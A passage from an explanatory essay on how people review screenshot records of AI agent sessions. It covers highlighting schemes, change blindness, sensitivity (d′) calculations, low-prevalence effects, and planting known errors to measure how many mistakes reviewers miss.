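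This is also why the results from mammography and radar don't apply directly to difference highlights. A box on an X-ray marks a spot already judged to be a possible cancer. In the replay study, people's task was to report the significant changes. Smallman and St. John suggest that designers could ask operators which changes matter to them, and give the example of someone who cares only when an aircraft drops below 10,000 feet. Software with that rule compares the altitude with a fixed limit, so its alerts can indicate danger as well as change. The equivalent for the carton order is a rule that the quantity must be 12.

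### What to mark

Software for reviewing screenshots could mark every changed pixel, only the changed fields, mismatches with the expected-value list, or the values the agent is about to submit. Each option produces different marks on the same order form.

| What the software marks | Quantity | Date | Recipient | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every changed pixel | Marked | Unmarked | Marked, right or wrong | No close test; the red circles and triangles marked whole aircraft |
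| Changed fields only | Marked | Unmarked | Marked, right or wrong | CHEX and Phosphor, on radar displays and interface controls |
| Mismatches with the expected-value list | Marked | Marked | Marked only if wrong | Double entry, in which a computer flags typed values that don't match |
| Values about to be submitted | Marked, right or wrong | Marked, right or wrong | Marked, right or wrong | Ballot review screens, which show the final choices but mostly don't highlight them |

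None of these designs appears to have been tested on agent screenshots in a controlled experiment. The tests in the last column used other tasks, so they show that an idea can work but not how well it would work for reviewing agent sessions.

Marking every changed pixel is the easiest method to build, but it produces the most false marks. In the calculation, h may be fairly high for errors that come from a change, but q is likely to be low.

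Marking only changed fields removes most of the clutter and lets the software show the old value beside the new one. But it marks correct and wrong changes the same way, and it can't mark a default that was left unchanged.

Marking mismatches deals with both problems, because the software compares each value with what the user asked for. It would mark all three errors in the carton order but not a correct recipient. False marks would come mostly from differences in format or mistakes in the list. Marking mismatches is the most promising of the four for values the reviewer can write down in advance, given how few errors double entry left in the student typists' data.

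Relying too much on the list could still be a problem, because it can't cover every side effect. A reviewer who sees no mismatches may approve an order with an extra product in the basket. Marking changed fields as well, in a different colour, would show that a second product had appeared and leave the reviewer to decide whether anyone asked for it.

Marking the values about to be submitted involves no comparison. It shows the reviewer which fields the supplier will receive, including the unchanged date, and therefore where to look. The experiments on voting suggest that reviewers also need a written list.

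### When to show the marks

Showing reviewers the form before the marks could reduce over-reliance on the marks. Kunar compared showing boxes together with the X-ray to showing them only after people had searched it themselves. People missed fewer cancers overall when the boxes came second, and they didn't raise more false alarms. American regulations already require doctors to look at the X-ray alone first.

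People may be less thorough on the first pass if they know the marks are coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image when they knew the software would mark it afterwards. The lower miss rate in Kunar's experiment suggests that the second look more than made up for any loss, at least for students searching X-rays.

Highlights work less well when people have to ask for them. When Kunar made them optional, people used them on only 34% of trials. A review tool could instead ask the reviewer to enter what they see in the listed fields before it automatically highlights the frame. The reviewer would then read the delivery date before any highlight drew attention away from it, and would still have a second chance to notice that 12 had become 21.

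## Measuring how many errors a reviewer misses

To find out whether a written list or highlighted frames help reviewers miss fewer errors, an organisation can put known errors into some session records and count how many the reviewers report. The reviewers can't judge this themselves, because they don't know about the errors they miss.

### What people believe they would notice

In 2000, Daniel Levin and colleagues told students about changes made in films and during real conversations in earlier experiments, and asked whether they would have noticed them. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that the students predicted 83% success in noticing changes that only 11% of people in the original experiments had noticed. Psychologists call this overconfidence change blindness blindness.

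Beck and colleagues then measured predictions and performance with the same photographs. They asked 102 students to search a photograph for a pair of glasses that wasn't there. When a student finished searching, the screen went white for 200 milliseconds and the photograph returned with one object replaced by another. Only 38% could name the change, although 83% of a separate group predicted that they would notice most such changes. With four objects in the photograph, 65% noticed the change, but with ten, which is far fewer than most web pages contain, only 9% did.

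People who knew that something would change did much better, and 91% of them found most of the changes. Their predictions were about right. People seem to judge fairly well what they will notice when they are looking for a change, but don't realise how much they miss while doing something else. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness*, trace this overconfidence to a belief that important events attract attention automatically.

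People can still misjudge how much they overlook after doing the task themselves. In *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception* (Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust, 2011), 40 students found changes in flickering pictures and then estimated when each change had first appeared, which showed how long they thought they had overlooked it. Their estimates depended partly on how long the search had taken and partly on feedback about earlier trials, which the researchers had falsified. The absence of complaints after a reviewer approves hundreds of records is also feedback, and it may be just as misleading.

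In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, people who had just missed a change and people who had spotted it gave similar estimates of how many others would notice a different change. A demonstration in a training session may therefore do little to improve a reviewer's judgement of other changes, although Simons and Ambinder hope that experiencing change blindness will make people more vigilant.

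Reviewers' confidence can be some guide to their accuracy. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, people who knew to look for changes detected about 75% of them, and their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well on average. But in the Magentic-UI and coding studies, people checking real agent work were sometimes confident in wrong answers, so an organisation needs to compare reviewers' confidence with known errors before relying on it.

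### A test with planted errors

The following test uses planted errors to compare three ways of reviewing: plain flipping between frames, difference highlights and an expected-value list.

1. Collect real session records and check each against the instruction and the data the site stored, so that the records meant to be correct really are.
2. Make a second version of each record with one error in it, such as two swapped digits, an extra letter in an address or a default date left unchanged.
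3. Assign versions and methods to reviewers at random. Each reviewer sees a given record only once, and every record appears with all three methods across the group.
4. Ask whether the reviewer would approve the task and, if not, which field is wrong and in which frame.
5. Record the answer, the place reported, the time taken and the reviewer's confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

The rotation in step 3 prevents a method from looking good only because it got the easy records, as may have happened in the second Magentic-UI study. The order of the methods should also vary, since reviewers improve with practice.

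Reviewers need to identify where the error is because they can reject a record for the wrong reason. For example, someone who rejects the carton order over its delivery charge, which is correct, hasn't found the wrong quantity. The review tool can also log which frames reviewers open, but the log can't replace their answers because it doesn't show what they noticed. *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn*, a study of change blindness in screen recordings, cites research in which people looked directly at something before and after it changed and still didn't notice the change.

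The methods should work in the test as they would in daily use. If someone adds the highlights by hand and marks every planted error, the test will overstate how much highlighting helps, because real software would miss some errors. Reviewers should write their own expected-value lists in the test if they will have to do so at work.

### Miss rate, false alarms and sensitivity

The miss rate is the share of errors that the reviewer fails to report. The false alarm rate is the share of correct records that the reviewer rejects. A test needs to measure both, because a reviewer who rejects every record has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

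Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every record gives the reviewer some feeling that something is wrong. The feeling varies from record to record but is stronger on average when there is an error. The reviewer rejects a record when the feeling exceeds some threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average feeling for wrong records and the average for correct ones:

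d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong records that the reviewer rejects, or one minus the miss rate, and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524, and 10% becomes −1.282.

In this invented data set, reviewers use each method to judge 40 altered and 40 intact records. Whenever they reject an altered record, they name the altered field.

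| Method | Altered records rejected | Intact records rejected | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flipping | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 30% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Highlights | 36 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 10% | 30% | 1.81 |
| Expected-value list | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 10% | 2.56 |

For plain flipping, the calculation is:

d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.81

In this example, reviewers missed as few errors with highlights as with the list, but only the list made them better at telling wrong records from correct ones. The d′ for highlights is the same as for plain flipping, so the highlights only made reviewers more willing to reject records.

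The reviewer who rejects everything has H = 1 and F = 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, also use, replaces a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a share of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of records behind that share. With 40 records of each kind, both shares become 0.9875:

d′ = 2.24 − 2.24 = 0

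A reviewer who approves everything also scores zero.

A higher d′ doesn't necessarily mean lower costs. If one wrong payment costs more than a hundred unnecessary second checks, an organisation may prefer reviewers who reject readily. It should therefore publish the miss rate and false alarm rate alongside d′.

### How many errors to plant

Small tests give very uncertain miss rates. To estimate a miss rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the approximate number of planted errors is:

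n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a miss rate near 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01 ≈ 81

This is the number for one method, so a comparison of three needs about 243 judgements of altered records, plus the intact ones.

Telling two methods apart can take more planted errors. Suppose plain flipping has a true miss rate of 30%, and the organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The test needs about 59 planted errors per method if the better method's miss rate is 10%, and about 291 per method if it is 20%.

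A reviewer who finds all 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.095.

These formulas assume that the judgements are independent, but judgements by the same reviewer tend to be correlated because some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer judges k altered records and any two of their judgements have a correlation of r, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r. With nine records each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.8, so the study needs 146 judgements instead of 81. The same problem arises when many people judge the same few errors, so it is better to plant many different errors than to show everyone the same four.

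### Why people miss rare errors more often

Half of the records in the invented test contain an error. A reviewer whose agent is usually right might see an error in one record out of 50, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage and cancers in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

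Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People became much less willing to say a target was there (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity didn't reliably change (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in willingness may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers left weak results unpublished.

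If d′ stays the same, an organisation can estimate the miss rate in daily work from a test full of errors. It needs the false alarm rate in daily work, which it can get by rechecking the records that reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers with the expected-value list have a false alarm rate of 10% in the test but only 2% at work. Then:

z(H) = d′ + z(F) = 2.56 − 2.05 = 0.51

This corresponds to H ≈ 0.69. The miss rate at work would be about 31%, three times the 10% in the test.

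The correction underestimates the miss rate if reviewers stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Suppose the same reviewers approve 30% of their records at work without really looking and judge the rest as they did in the test. They would find 0.7 × 90% = 63% of errors, a miss rate of 37%. Their false alarm rate would fall to 7%, so the formula would predict a miss rate of only 14%.

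Making errors as rare in the test as they are at work is safer, but it takes many records. With one planted error in every 50 records, 81 errors require 4,050 records. An organisation can spread the test over several months of ordinary reviewing and count the agent's own errors when deciding how many to plant.

Nobody seems to have measured the low-prevalence effect in people reviewing agent records, and the effect may not appear when errors are moderately common. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, people detected about the same proportion of changes when 25% of trials contained one as when 75% did. The correction therefore matters most for agents that rarely make mistakes.

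### Planting errors in daily work

Airport security already tests its staff this way. Becker and colleagues describe a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots the item, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to take more training.

Planted errors can also change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters and added trials that always contained a target. After each added trial, they told the students where the target was. In an experiment with eye tracking, the added trials raised detection of targets in the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%. A miss rate measured with planted errors may therefore be too low for reviewers who don't regularly encounter them. However, the students had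 one added trial for every three ordinary ones, so planting one error in 50 records would probably have a smaller effect.

It is uncertain whether the benefit comes with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms increased in earlier experiments with bursts of frequent targets, while Becker and colleagues found no increase.

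Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect is larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, probably because they keep hearing that there was nothing to find. Reviewers should therefore get feedback on planted errors, but they don't need confirmation after each correct record. The organisation must also withdraw any planted record before someone acts on it, for example by calling the supplier to correct an order that was never wrong.

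### Designs that give misleading results

A test that tells reviewers to expect errors will probably underestimate how many they miss. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people did far better when they knew that something would change. Reviewers should know that their employer sometimes plants errors, but not when, and the test should ask them the same question as their daily work, which is whether they would approve the task.

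If all the planted errors are of one type, reviewers soon learn where to look. After a few wrong quantities, they will check the quantity first and neglect the recipient. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters but planted only one of them, detection of the other didn't improve. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* likewise found that people detect more common kinds of target more often. A test should mix the types of error that agents make and report a miss rate for each type with enough errors to estimate one.

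An error that appears in the agent's final summary tests whether reviewers read the text. If the agent writes "I ordered 21 cartons" when the user asked for a different number, a reviewer can catch the mistake without opening a screenshot. In some records, the summary should therefore give the value the user asked for while the form shows another, as happens when a page changes a number after the agent types it. Some errors should also be visible only in the middle of the record, so that reviewers can't do well by checking only the last screenshot.

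Editing a screenshot can leave traces that reveal the error. If someone paints "21" over "12" in an image editor, the digits may have a slightly different typeface or a pale box around them. Reviewers may notice the patch rather than the number, and highlighting software may mark it too. Changing the value in a copy of the web page and retaking the screenshots is better, including those of every later page that shows the quantity or the total. The intact records should go through the same process, so that a sharper image or a different file size doesn't reveal which records contain an error.
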